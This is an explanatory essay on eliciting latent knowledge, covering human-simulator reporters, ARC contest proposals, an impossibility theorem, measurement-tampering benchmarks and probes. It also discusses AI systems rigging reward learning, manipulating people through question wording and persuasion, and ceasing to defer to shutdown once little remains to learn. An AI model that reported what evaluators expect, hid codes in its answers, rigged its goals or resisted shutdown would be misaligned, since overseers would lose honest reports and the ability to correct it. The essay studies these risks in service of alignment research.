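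However, training could produce a better human simulator that imitates an ideal observer who checks all 100 weaknesses. It would match the operator's labels but still miss an attack that relied on a fact about transistors that no human knew.

Programmers already use hidden tests to check AI-written code. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for detecting when AI systems cheat on programming tests, withholds some tests so that a solution written only to pass the visible ones should fail the others. It found very little cheating that passed all the hidden tests when the problem was unambiguous. It also found that some honest solutions failed a hidden test because they were too slow or missed an unusual case. People can write these hidden tests because they know the right outputs, but they can't write them for something they can't check.

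More sensors would also make human simulation harder, since the simulator has to work out what all of them would show. Christiano suggested that AI helpers could design ways of observing the world so ingenious that the intended mapping would become simpler than the human simulator. But people would have to understand how the new readings related to the world, and they would need a trustworthy AI to explain this. Even a very capable helper might only be able to build smaller and smaller cameras.

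AI helpers could instead improve people's understanding by doing science and explaining the results. But training a network to predict something may take much less computation than training one that can also explain it. For example, a program that predicts how proteins fold probably takes less computation to train than one that can explain why each protein folds as it does. If computation is limited, the predictor could still contain knowledge that people and their helpers lack.

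Christiano, Cotra and Xu then suppose that people adopt the best predictive model that can be found with the same budget. That model may contain nothing that looks like a diamond or a robber, and people would again have to find the mapping from its concepts to theirs.

### Restricting the mapping

Other proposals look for a property that the intended mapping has and the indirect one lacks. One candidate is continuity. Suppose a robber puts a screen in front of the camera that shows a film of the untouched diamond. The robber tries this repeatedly, putting up the screen in one second, then half a second, then a quarter, until on the tenth attempt it goes up between two frames of the video. Very little changes between the ninth attempt and the tenth, and the direct translator reports a theft both times. The human simulator reports a theft on the first nine attempts but says the diamond is safe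 on the tenth. The example comes from *ELK prize results*, the Alignment Research Center's account of a contest it held in early 2022, in which Sam Marks won a prize for proposing that reporters be continuous.

A small change in the world may correspond to a large change inside the predictor, and vice versa. If the predictor stores its beliefs as sentences, inserting the word "not" barely changes a sentence but reverses its meaning. A direct translator's answers would then change sharply in response to a small change in the predictor, and a human simulator might look smoother.

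Christiano also mentioned conditional independence. Suppose there is a cat in the room half the time, and one time in ten someone has hacked the camera to show a cat, whether or not there is one. The two events are independent, but after seeing a cat on the video, a person should put the chance of a real cat at 91 per cent, of a hack at 18 per cent and of both at 9 per cent. If the events were still independent, the chance of both would be about 17 per cent. Requiring the AI's reports to keep them independent in each case would therefore rule out a reporter that gave all the person's probabilities, but not one that picked the single most convincing story, "a cat and no hack", and reported it as certain.

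Human simulators may also need more computation, because they reason through the person's whole world model to answer a single question. A direct translator can reuse work that the predictor has already done. Christiano, Cotra and Xu thought that a penalty on computation was more promising than their other ideas. The penalty would help only if the training cases included problems that were hard for the human simulator and much easier for the direct translator. Some problems, such as reading an encrypted message, could be too hard for both.

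Another proposal was to reward reporters that could answer before the predictor had finished working out the video. A direct translator can answer as soon as the predictor has worked out that the diamond is gone. But if a robber tampers with the camera first and will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice, the predictor can work out what people will believe before it works out whether the theft takes place.

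The prize contest drew 197 proposals, and ARC awarded $274,000 to the best of them. Besides continuity, they included these:

| Proposal | Why it might favour the direct translator | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| Reward answers that vary with the predictor's internal state | The human simulator gives the same answer for a real diamond and a perfect fake | The human simulator can use the internal state as a source of random numbers and vary its answers at random |
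| Reward answers that help another AI, for instance to guess the predictor's state | True answers contain useful information | The reporter can hide a code in answers that nobody can check, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon |
| Train reporters for a series of stronger predictors, changing the reporter as little as possible each time | Direct translation may be simplest for a weak predictor, and small changes may preserve it | A stronger predictor may represent the world in a completely new way, and human simulation may be the smaller addition |
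| Change the predictor's state until one answer changes, then check that the other answers still make sense | The direct translator's answers depend on the same internal facts | The reporter can treat the change as a coded instruction and simulate a person imagining a different world |
| Train on increasingly careful evaluators and extrapolate | The most careful evaluator imaginable would be right | The reporter may learn to imitate an evaluator only slightly better than those in training |

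*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) applies something like the last idea to language models. The model is trained with evaluators ranging from poor to good and receives information about how good each one is. Users then request the answer that an ideal evaluator would approve. The Alignment Research Center had already considered labelling evaluators by quality, but objected that the model could learn how the people who made the data would behave at each level, and then behave badly at a level that no real evaluator had reached.

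These objections are less serious than their number makes them seem, because ARC rejects a proposal as soon as anyone can describe a plausible case in which it fails, however unlikely. They show that none of these ideas is guaranteed to work, but some could still work on the networks people actually build.

### The impossibility theorem

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a general result about training an AI with feedback on its answers. In one example, an AI learns to judge whether pieces of code are correct, and an engineer rewards it for each judgment the engineer agrees with. Let Y be the truth about a piece of code, E the engineer's verdict and D the AI's answer. An honest AI reports what it thinks is most likely true. An "evaluation simulator", the paper's more general term for the human simulator, reports what it expects the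 engineer to say.

The theorem makes three main assumptions:

- The engineer is always right during training, but would be wrong in some other situation.
- The reward depends only on whether D matches E.
- The training method is indifferent between all AIs that give the best possible answers in training. As far as the developers know, it could produce any of them.

Friedl and colleagues prove that training may produce the evaluation simulator by comparing an AI that aims for D = Y with one that aims for D = E. Because E = Y throughout training, both AIs give the same answers there and get full marks. A training method that doesn't favor one over the other may produce either. When the engineer later overlooks a subtle bug, the first AI reports it and the second doesn't.

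A companion theorem covers the case where an engineer makes mistakes during training. If the AI can learn to predict those mistakes, every AI that earns the highest possible reward is an evaluation simulator. Purely random mistakes don't necessarily have this effect.

According to Friedl and colleagues' summary of the impossibility result, no strategy based on feedback that "depends only on agent behaviour" can produce an honest AI "with certainty". A method that inspects the network, or that is known to favour some kinds of network over others, isn't indifferent, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. All real training methods favour some kinds of network over others, but developers don't know whether they favour honest ones. Because the theorem concerns certainty, it would hold even if training produced an evaluation simulator only once in a billion attempts, and it gives no estimate of how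 often this happens.

The theorem also assumes that the AI and the developers divide the world into the same variables, and that each question clearly refers to one of them. So an AI can report what people would believe even when it is clear what their words mean. Matching concepts is an additional problem.

### If the AI chooses the questions

Friedl and colleagues don't discuss an AI that asks people questions, but their proof seems to apply to one if the AI's prediction of each reply counts as its answer and the person's actual reply counts as the feedback. By choosing questions, the AI changes which situations it gets replies about, but the theorem applies to any collection of situations in which people are always right, provided that they would be wrong in some other situation. So c and c* will predict the same replies to whichever questions the AI chooses, as long as people can answer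 them correctly.

The AI might ask, "If the video and the room differed, would you mean the room?" The person would say yes, but the AI still has to interpret "the room", which under c* means the room as someone watching the video would believe it to be. Quine's linguist had the same difficulty when asking whether this was the same gavagai as that. Confusing rabbits with rabbit parts seemed harmless, but under c* an AI told to keep a cat in the room could hack the camera instead.

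An AI that chooses its questions can work out where two mappings on its list differ and ask people to go and look there. Suppose one video in 1,000 is a flawless fake. As with the moissanite, checking at random could take thousands of visits, but the AI could send people straight to the room shown in the fake video. It would be using its internal state to pick the room, so the method would no longer depend only on behaviour. This works only if the intended mapping is already on the AI's list and a visit would expose the fake.

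### Can a finite set of answers go far enough?

Another argument is more pessimistic about what any finite set of answers can achieve. It concerns "automated ontology identification", meaning a procedure that takes people's answers to a limited set of easy cases and finds the matching concept in an AI's world model. Suppose the procedure meets two requirements:

- Safety: it never answers "yes" when the true answer is "no".
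- Generalization: it correctly answers "yes" in at least one case outside the easy set.

Each new "yes" must be correct, so its case can join the easy cases. The procedure can then run again on the larger set with a new predictor. If there is always another useful predictor, the process can stop only when the set includes every case. A few narrow answers would then have determined how to apply the concept everywhere.

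Proponents of this argument find that implausible, because extending a concept often depends on what people value. Suppose a robot surgeon turns a dog's body into its mirror image, down to the molecules. Every organ works, but the dog starves because it can't use any food on Earth. A mirror-image diamond, however, would be acceptable. Answers about ordinary dogs and diamonds don't seem to reveal this difference, so the proponents conclude that no procedure working from such answers can meet both requirements.

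They acknowledge that they haven't formally proved this. They haven't shown that the repeated process would reach every case, and they defined safety very strictly. If each round had a 1 per cent chance of adding a wrong "yes", the chance of getting through 100 rounds without one would be only about 37 per cent.

Several commenters rejected the conclusion. One pointed out that the procedure could answer "ambiguous" in strange cases. A system protecting a diamond could then choose plans that clearly kept it safe, without deciding whether a diamond taken apart and reassembled was the same one. Another noticed that the argument starts with questions that have objective answers but later applies its conclusion to cases where the question's meaning is in doubt. A third thought that many cases people couldn't label were still perfectly clear, and that these were the ones that mattered.

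The proponents replied that a procedure would need information about people's values to detect when it had gone too far, such as the fact that rotating a dog is harmless and mirroring it isn't. This is a problem for words like "healthy" or "person". It matters much less for the hacked camera, because there is no doubt about what it means for a room to be empty. An AI could fail to extend "healthy" to mirrored dogs and still report every missing cat.

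### Telling real outcomes from faked ones

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, built four datasets to test whether a program can detect faked outcomes without having seen any labeled as fake. Each example includes several measurements of whether something good happened. In a small "trusted" part of the data, the measurements are always right. In the "untrusted" part, sometimes every measurement indicates success even though the real outcome was a failure. The programs learn from the measurements, and the researchers use the true labels mainly for scoring.

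One set consists of short programs that move objects in and out of a virtual vault. The three measurements are the shininess of the shiniest object, the hardness of the hardest object, and whether the vault's printed description mentions a diamond. In one fake, the code fixes the shininess reading and the description in advance and leaves a hard rock where the diamond had been. Each version of this set has 5,000 trusted training examples and 20,000 untrusted ones. Fakes make up 10 per cent of the untrusted examples, and real successes confirmed by all the measurements make up 40 per cent.

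In another set, GPT-4 wrote stories about an AI that must earn a certain profit and may plan to deceive the auditor instead. GPT-4 also supplied the measurements and the "truth", so the test is only a rough stand-in for real events. The score is the probability that a program rates a randomly chosen real success above a randomly chosen fake, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination.

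The best method on these two sets looks for signs of tampering in the network's internal state. Roger and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads this state, to recognise cases where only some of the measurements indicate success, because in such cases an attempt at tampering has often partly failed. They then applied the probe to cases where every measurement indicated success.

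Daniels and colleagues compared this method with ACE and DivDis, which train classifiers that fit the same labels but disagree on new examples. About 10 per cent of the untrusted examples were fakes. The probe scored 0.985 on the vault programs and 0.961 on the stories. ACE came within 0.01 of the probe on the vault programs and did less well on the stories, but still scored far higher than simple methods. DivDis scored lower than ACE on both. In the original study, the probe scored only 0.95 and 0.86. Daniels and colleagues suspect that small differences in training explain the gap, so a difference of a few hundredths between methods may not be meaningful.

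ACE and DivDis didn't use the untrusted measurements, so they might still work against an AI that never left traces of a failed attempt. But ACE's training did use the fact that tampering in this test only ever makes a failure look like a success. The same fact shows that when the two classifiers disagree, the one that says "no" matches the intended concept. So nobody had to ask a person, who would have chosen wrongly by looking at the measurements.

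The other two sets were harder. One contains functions that pass all their listed tests, though some of the functions are wrong. No method came close to a classifier trained on the true labels, and even that classifier did poorly. On the stories, by contrast, a classifier trained on the true labels was nearly perfect. The network therefore contained the information needed to distinguish real successes from fakes, but this information was difficult to extract without true labels.

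More recent work suggests that networks often contain the right answer even when they output a wrong one. *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose* (2026) describes earlier experiments with "quirky" language models, which researchers trained to make systematic mistakes whenever the name "Bob" appeared. Probes on the middle layers could still often recover the right answer. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second personality inside the model to reveal information the model contains, on the theory that the model can produce a better explanation of its workings than an outside program can.

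*MechELK* (2026) tries to change the answer directly. It finds a direction v in the network's internal state that seems to represent what the network knows, and adds a multiple of it:

new state = old state + λ × v

The researchers choose the strength λ that gives the most correct answers on questions where they already know what the network knows.

These results make it more plausible that the intended mapping is simple, since a linear probe is about as simple as a mapping can be. But the researchers knew the right answers because they had planted the quirky models' mistakes. Nobody has a correct label for a flawless fake, so a probe that tracks "what a well-informed person would say" could pass every available test and still misclassify the fake as a cat.

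Extra training on the cases of interest can also backfire. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) studied language models that answer questions about another model's internal state. The researchers trained some of these further on the internal states of models that were hiding a secret word. This training could create blind spots for particular concepts instead of producing specialists.

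## The effects of asking, and acting while doubt remains

An AI that asks people questions chooses whom to ask, what to show them and how to word the question, and each of these choices can change the answer. Suppose an AI has to make as many diamonds as it can, and a person's reply will decide whether cut glass counts. The person will probably say "yes" if shown a photograph of a sparkling glass stone, but "no" if shown the same stone with a chemical analysis. If the AI is scored by whichever concept the person confirms, it does best by showing the photograph, because glass is much easier to make than diamond.

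### Rigging the answer

In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) worked out when an agent can do this kind of thing. Their agent pursues its reward function while still learning it. In their main example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and the parent's answer decides which. Banking is easier to succeed in, so the reward for success is 10 for a banker and 1 for a doctor.

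A learning process here is a rule that gives the probability of each reward function R after any complete history h of what the agent did and observed. The process is uninfluenceable if the state of the world, μ, already fixes how likely each reward function is to be the right one, and the history only helps the agent work out which world it is in:

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h)

The sum runs over the possible worlds. A process is unriggable if the reward function the agent will end up with is the same on average whatever the agent does. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes are still open to influence. The child's case can be of any kind, depending on what the child believes about the parents:

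| The child's belief | Kind of process | Effect of choosing a parent |
|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either career is equally likely | Uninfluenceable | None, since both parents report the same fact |
| Each parent is equally likely to say either, independently of the other | Unriggable but influenceable | "Banker" has a 50% chance either way, but if the parents disagree, the choice of parent decides the career |
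| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Riggable | The child picks the career by picking the parent |

In the riggable case, if asking the mother loses the child 1 point, the child will still ask her, because 10 − 1 = 9 points is better than the 1 point from asking the father. But asking her leaves the child worse off whether it becomes a banker or a doctor. An agent may also refuse to ask. In a simulation where both parents would say "doctor", the agent's goal was an even mixture of the two careers until it asked a parent. It therefore pursued the banker's money without asking, scoring 4.9 by its mixed goal and −0.1 by the correct goal.

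Unriggable processes can go wrong too. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent will play white or black at chess, and the agent gets a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can arrange to get the reward if the other side wins instead. The reward is still equally likely to be for white winning or for black winning, so the process is unriggable, but the agent will make the swap because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

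An AI that treats answers purely as evidence can't expect its questions to push its beliefs in a chosen direction. In the earlier example with four candidates for "diamond", a carbon lattice of any origin had a probability of 0.4. Asking about the laboratory-grown grit would raise this to 0.8 or lower it to 0, with equal chances, so the average stays at 0.4. Such an AI would also gain nothing from asking about the photograph of glass, because it would expect a "yes" whichever concept the person had. Designers could check whether an AI expects a question to raise the probability of one candidate on average. If it does, it isn't treating the answer purely as evidence.

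Armstrong and colleagues also show how to make any learning process uninfluenceable. If someone tells an agent to pursue whatever goal is in an envelope an hour from now, the agent can write the goal itself. It gains nothing by writing the goal if the instruction is instead to pursue the goal that people would have put there had they never switched the agent on. But the agent then has to work out what would have happened, and designers have to settle a great deal in advance. According to Armstrong and colleagues, a process that people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable.

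Arbital similarly requires the AI to treat a category's boundaries as a "historical fact", not as something its own future choices will help decide. Under this rule, "diamond" means what it meant to the person when they gave the instruction, so the AI would gain nothing by later persuading them that glass counts. The rule works well when the person had a settled concept. It helps less with whether a chimpanzee is a "person", where there may have been no fact to preserve and someone has to decide. A partial remedy would be to aim for the decision people would have made without the AI's influence, and to have someone other than the AI write the question.

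### How far questions move people

Some experiments from 2025 and 2026 are relevant, though none both gave an AI a stake in the answer and let it write the questions. In *An Experimental Comparison of AI-Enabled Semi-Structured Interviews and Fixed Surveys*, Austin, Hohe and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,243 people to different kinds of survey on immigration and tariffs. One proposal would let undocumented immigrants stay legally under certain conditions. The AI interviewer was instructed not to ask leading questions, but people who talked to it before rating this proposal were 0.35 points more favourable on a seven-point scale. Ratings of tariffs didn't change. The interview may not explain the whole shift, because that group's rating question began with a statement that they had now thought the issue through.

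Other participants rated each policy, explained their view to the AI, and rated the policy again later. They were 13 percentage points more likely to change their answer on immigration than people who only gave ratings, and 8 points more likely on tariffs. A fixed question asking people why they held their view made a change 6 points more likely on immigration and had no clear effect on tariffs. So having to give reasons probably accounts for part of the change. Answers also became slightly more extreme after the AI interview, by about 0.06 points for immigration and 0.05 for tariffs.

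Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, changed only the wording of a question. People compared two routes for a vehicle that earns points on a grid. One group saw "Which path do you prefer?" and another saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" The second wording shifted choices slightly towards the route that earned more points in the stretch shown. A third wording, about "better decision-making", had no significant effect. Each group had only nine people. In a follow-up with ten per group, one new wording significantly shifted choices towards a standard the researchers hadn't intended, so even a well-meaning designer may not know which way a question will shift people's answers.

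An AI that tried to persuade people could probably have a larger effect. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) compared ten strategies that a language model used in debates with people and found that "source-related inquiry" was the most likely to shift a person's stance. A study in *Science*, which LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025) summarises, found that arguments packed with information were the most convincing and that the most persuasive arguments tended to be the least accurate. Separating questions often have to include information, such as what a stone is made of, so an AI could influence the answer by choosing which facts to mention.

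Current models also take sides. Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026), in *Advising or Convincing?*, made six models choose between two positions on each of 220 contested questions. In new conversations, they asked the models for help thinking through each question and said which way the user leaned. The replies criticised the user's position one-sidedly 46 per cent of the time when the user leaned against the model's choice, and 16 per cent of the time when the user agreed with it. In 85 per cent of the critical replies, the model didn't disclose a view of its own. The models pushed their positions hardest on moral dilemmas, which is worrying when people are being asked about a word like "person".

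Pradhan and colleagues studied advice rather than questions, and they measured what the models wrote but not whether it changed anyone's opinion. Researchers could test questions in much the same way by making a model choose between two meanings of a word, having it draft questions about the word in a new conversation, and checking whether the drafts favour the meaning it chose.

### Finding the people to ask

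All of this assumes that the AI knows whom to ask. "Programmer" is also a concept in the AI's world model, and an AI that loses track of it can't ask the programmers what it means. Arbital considers defining a programmer's reply as whatever arrives through a particular camera, but the AI might then care about the camera's signal and not about the people in front of it. Arbital also considers a broader definition, which would let the AI recognise its programmers through a new camera but would bring back the original problem of finding a human concept in the AI's model.

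Christiano argues that an AI can relearn a word the way it first learned it, and he applies this argument to "programmer" too. But he thinks it more likely that the AI's beliefs about what the word refers to will adjust automatically along with its beliefs about physics, and will even help it revise its beliefs about physics. This seems convincing for physics, since people who learn that everything is made of quantum fields can still recognize their colleagues.

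As with the tanks, the AI may have learned the wrong concept. "The person who wrote my code", "the person using this account" and "an employee of this company" may all pick out the same people throughout training. But if someone steals a password, an AI that learned "the person using this account" will take its answers from the thief. It could even rig the process by giving the account to someone with convenient opinions. Repeating the original training would not rule out any of the three concepts.

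One commenter in Arbital's discussion of ambiguous concepts accepts that an AI can use its earlier and easier conclusions to guide later ones, but adds that designers need to think hard about how confident they are in the lowest levels. The regress therefore ends in something the AI can't check by asking. The best time to ask what "programmer" means is probably early, while all the candidate meanings still pick out the same people, so any of them will lead the AI to the right person.

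### When to stop asking

Questions take up people's time. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* describes a hypothetical household robot that would be practically useless because it checks with its owner before picking up a mug, rinsing a plate or touching a cushion. To decide whether another question is worth asking, an AI has to consider how the answer would change its actions, which expected information gain doesn't measure.

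Suppose an AI is 90 per cent sure of one of two mappings, and acting on the wrong one costs 100. If it acts now, its expected loss is 10. It could first ask a question that people answer correctly 90 per cent of the time. There is an 82 per cent chance that the answer will support the favoured mapping and raise its probability to about 99 per cent. Otherwise, the answer will lower it to 50 per cent. In neither case would the AI do better by switching to the other mapping, so its expected loss is still 10:

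0.82 × 1.2 + 0.18 × 50 = 10

The answer provides 0.21 bits of information but has no practical value. If people are right 95 per cent of the time, an unexpected answer lowers the probability of the favoured mapping to 32 per cent, so the AI switches. This cuts the expected loss from 10 to 5, so the question is worth asking if the loss from asking it is less than 5.

| Plan | Information gained (bits) | Expected loss |
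|---|---|---|
| Act now | 0 | 10 |
| Get one answer, 90% reliable | 0.21 | 10 |
| Get one answer, 95% reliable | 0.30 | 5 |
| Get one answer, 90% reliable, and a second if the first is unexpected | 0.31 | 2.8 |

The last row shows that the 90 per cent answer is worthless only if the AI can't ask a second question. The AI needs a second answer just 18 per cent of the time, but getting it then brings the loss well below that of a single 95 per cent answer, for almost the same amount of information. An AI that stopped as soon as the next question wasn't worth asking on its own would never discover this. The calculation assumes that errors in the two answers are independent.

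### Acting on more than one mapping

When an AI stops asking questions, it will usually still have several candidate concepts. One policy is to act only where they all agree. If a customer orders diamonds, a cut, mined stone with a carbon lattice counts under all four of the AI's candidates, so the AI can supply such stones without knowing which concept the customer had in mind. Arbital describes a related idea called conservatism, which means drawing a narrower boundary around the examples, even if it is more complicated. However, the AI then passes up cheaper stones that might have been fine. Sometimes no action satisfies every candidate, and agreement is weak evidence if the candidates share a mistake.

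A safe option of this kind also makes questions more useful. In the calculation above, suppose the AI can take an action that is acceptable under both mappings but has a loss of 6. If the AI does not ask, this action is better than acting on the favoured mapping, which has an expected loss of 10. If the AI first gets the 90 per cent reliable answer, it can act on the favoured mapping when the answer supports it and otherwise take the safe action. The expected loss then falls from 6 to about 2.1, a reduction of almost 4. Without the safe action, the same answer did not reduce the expected loss at all.

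Another policy is to pursue every candidate goal at once. In CoinRun, the agent that received no answer aimed for both the coin and the right-hand end, and got about half the improvement from knowing the right goal. Pursuing every goal is reasonable when the goals are compatible and there is enough time or material for all of them. It is also the cautious choice for some instructions. An AI told not to harm any person should probably avoid harming anything that counts as a person under any plausible candidate concept. But if an AI told to clear the weeds removed everything that counts as a weed under any candidate concept, it might dig up the roses. It should remove only what counts as a weed under all of them.

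An AI can also give each candidate a weight and maximize the weighted total of their scores. This takes account of both probabilities and stakes, so a candidate with a probability of 1 per cent can still block an action that would be disastrous if that candidate were right. Besides Arbital's objection that the likelier candidate may get all the material, this method has a problem with units. Suppose one candidate scores the world by the number of diamonds and another by the number of carbon atoms. A one-carat diamond contains about 10²² atoms, so the second candidate will dominate the total even if it is very unlikely. The scale doesn't affect behaviour when the AI uses a single mapping, but a mixture needs a common scale, which somebody has to choose, and that choice can determine what the AI does.

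The AI can also wait, which keeps its options open and gives people time to answer. This is attractive when mistakes are permanent, but some delays are harmful, and an AI waiting for a better answer may be reluctant to let anyone turn it off. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* considers an AI that has 100 rounds in which to act. It proposes an action, and the person tells it to shut down. The AI concludes that the action was bad, does nothing for the rest of the round, and proposes a different action in the next. Giving the person a third reply, "wait", solves the problem of the AI not staying off, because someone who wanted to hear another proposal would have said "wait". The AI can then take "shut down" to mean that no action it could propose is worth taking.

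### When there is nothing left to learn from people

That example comes from work on assistance games, in which a human and an AI share a goal that only the human knows. Defenders of the approach argue that an AI that is unsure of the goal has a reason to let people stop it. Suppose an action is worth 10 if the AI has the right mapping and −100 if it doesn't, while doing nothing is worth 0. If the AI is 90 per cent sure of its mapping, acting has an expected value of −1. Proposing the action to someone who will block it whenever the mapping is wrong has an expected value of 9.

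This reason gets weaker as the AI learns. At 99.9 per cent confidence, acting is worth 9.89 and proposing is worth 9.99, so asking may not be worth the person's time. If the person mistakenly blocks one good action in ten, proposing is worth 8.99, and the AI does better to act without asking.

Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI argues that this undermines the whole approach. In the exchange reproduced in Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), he points out that the AI will stop deferring once it expects no further evidence worth the effort of getting, even if it is still uncertain. Because it can foresee this, it already has a reason to avoid being turned off, finish learning from people, and then act on what it has learned. In the article's example, an AI believes people want the universe full of paperclips in their favourite colour. Once it asks and learns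 that the colour is red, it has no reason to consult people again.

Stuart Russell, who founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, replied that this could happen only if the designers had given zero probability to everything people really want. He said an AI that started with a broad range of possibilities would act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing. If its goal ended up slightly wrong but still gave people 99.9 per cent of the benefit, they would probably be far better off than if they relied on their own efforts. Yudkowsky answered that no rule anyone knows how to write down would end up anywhere near what people value. Other defenders accept that the AI will eventually stop deferring to people, much as parents don't obey a toddler who wishes them gone. But they expect it to learn for a very long time first, because so much would depend on getting the goal right.

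Astral Codex Ten concludes that the two sides mainly disagree about whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human goals that nobody can correct. A commenter on *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* similarly argues that human mistakes do little harm if the AI knows exactly how people go wrong, but that an AI with a wrong model of people, or one that never considered the right goal, can still be mistaken after learning all it can.

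This danger is real for concepts because the direct translator and the human simulator agree on every question that people can answer correctly, so an AI could run out of useful questions while favouring the wrong one. Russell's defence looks strong when the intended mapping is on the AI's list and people can answer the questions that separate it from the others.

A mapping that is right in 99.9 per cent of cases may also deliver far less than 99.9 per cent of the benefit. The two candidates in the moissanite example agreed on 999 stones out of 1,000. But if moissanite is cheaper to make, an AI that uses the wrong candidate and is told to make as many diamonds as possible may make only moissanite. It would be unwise to let such an AI's willingness to stop depend on how much it thinks it still has to learn.
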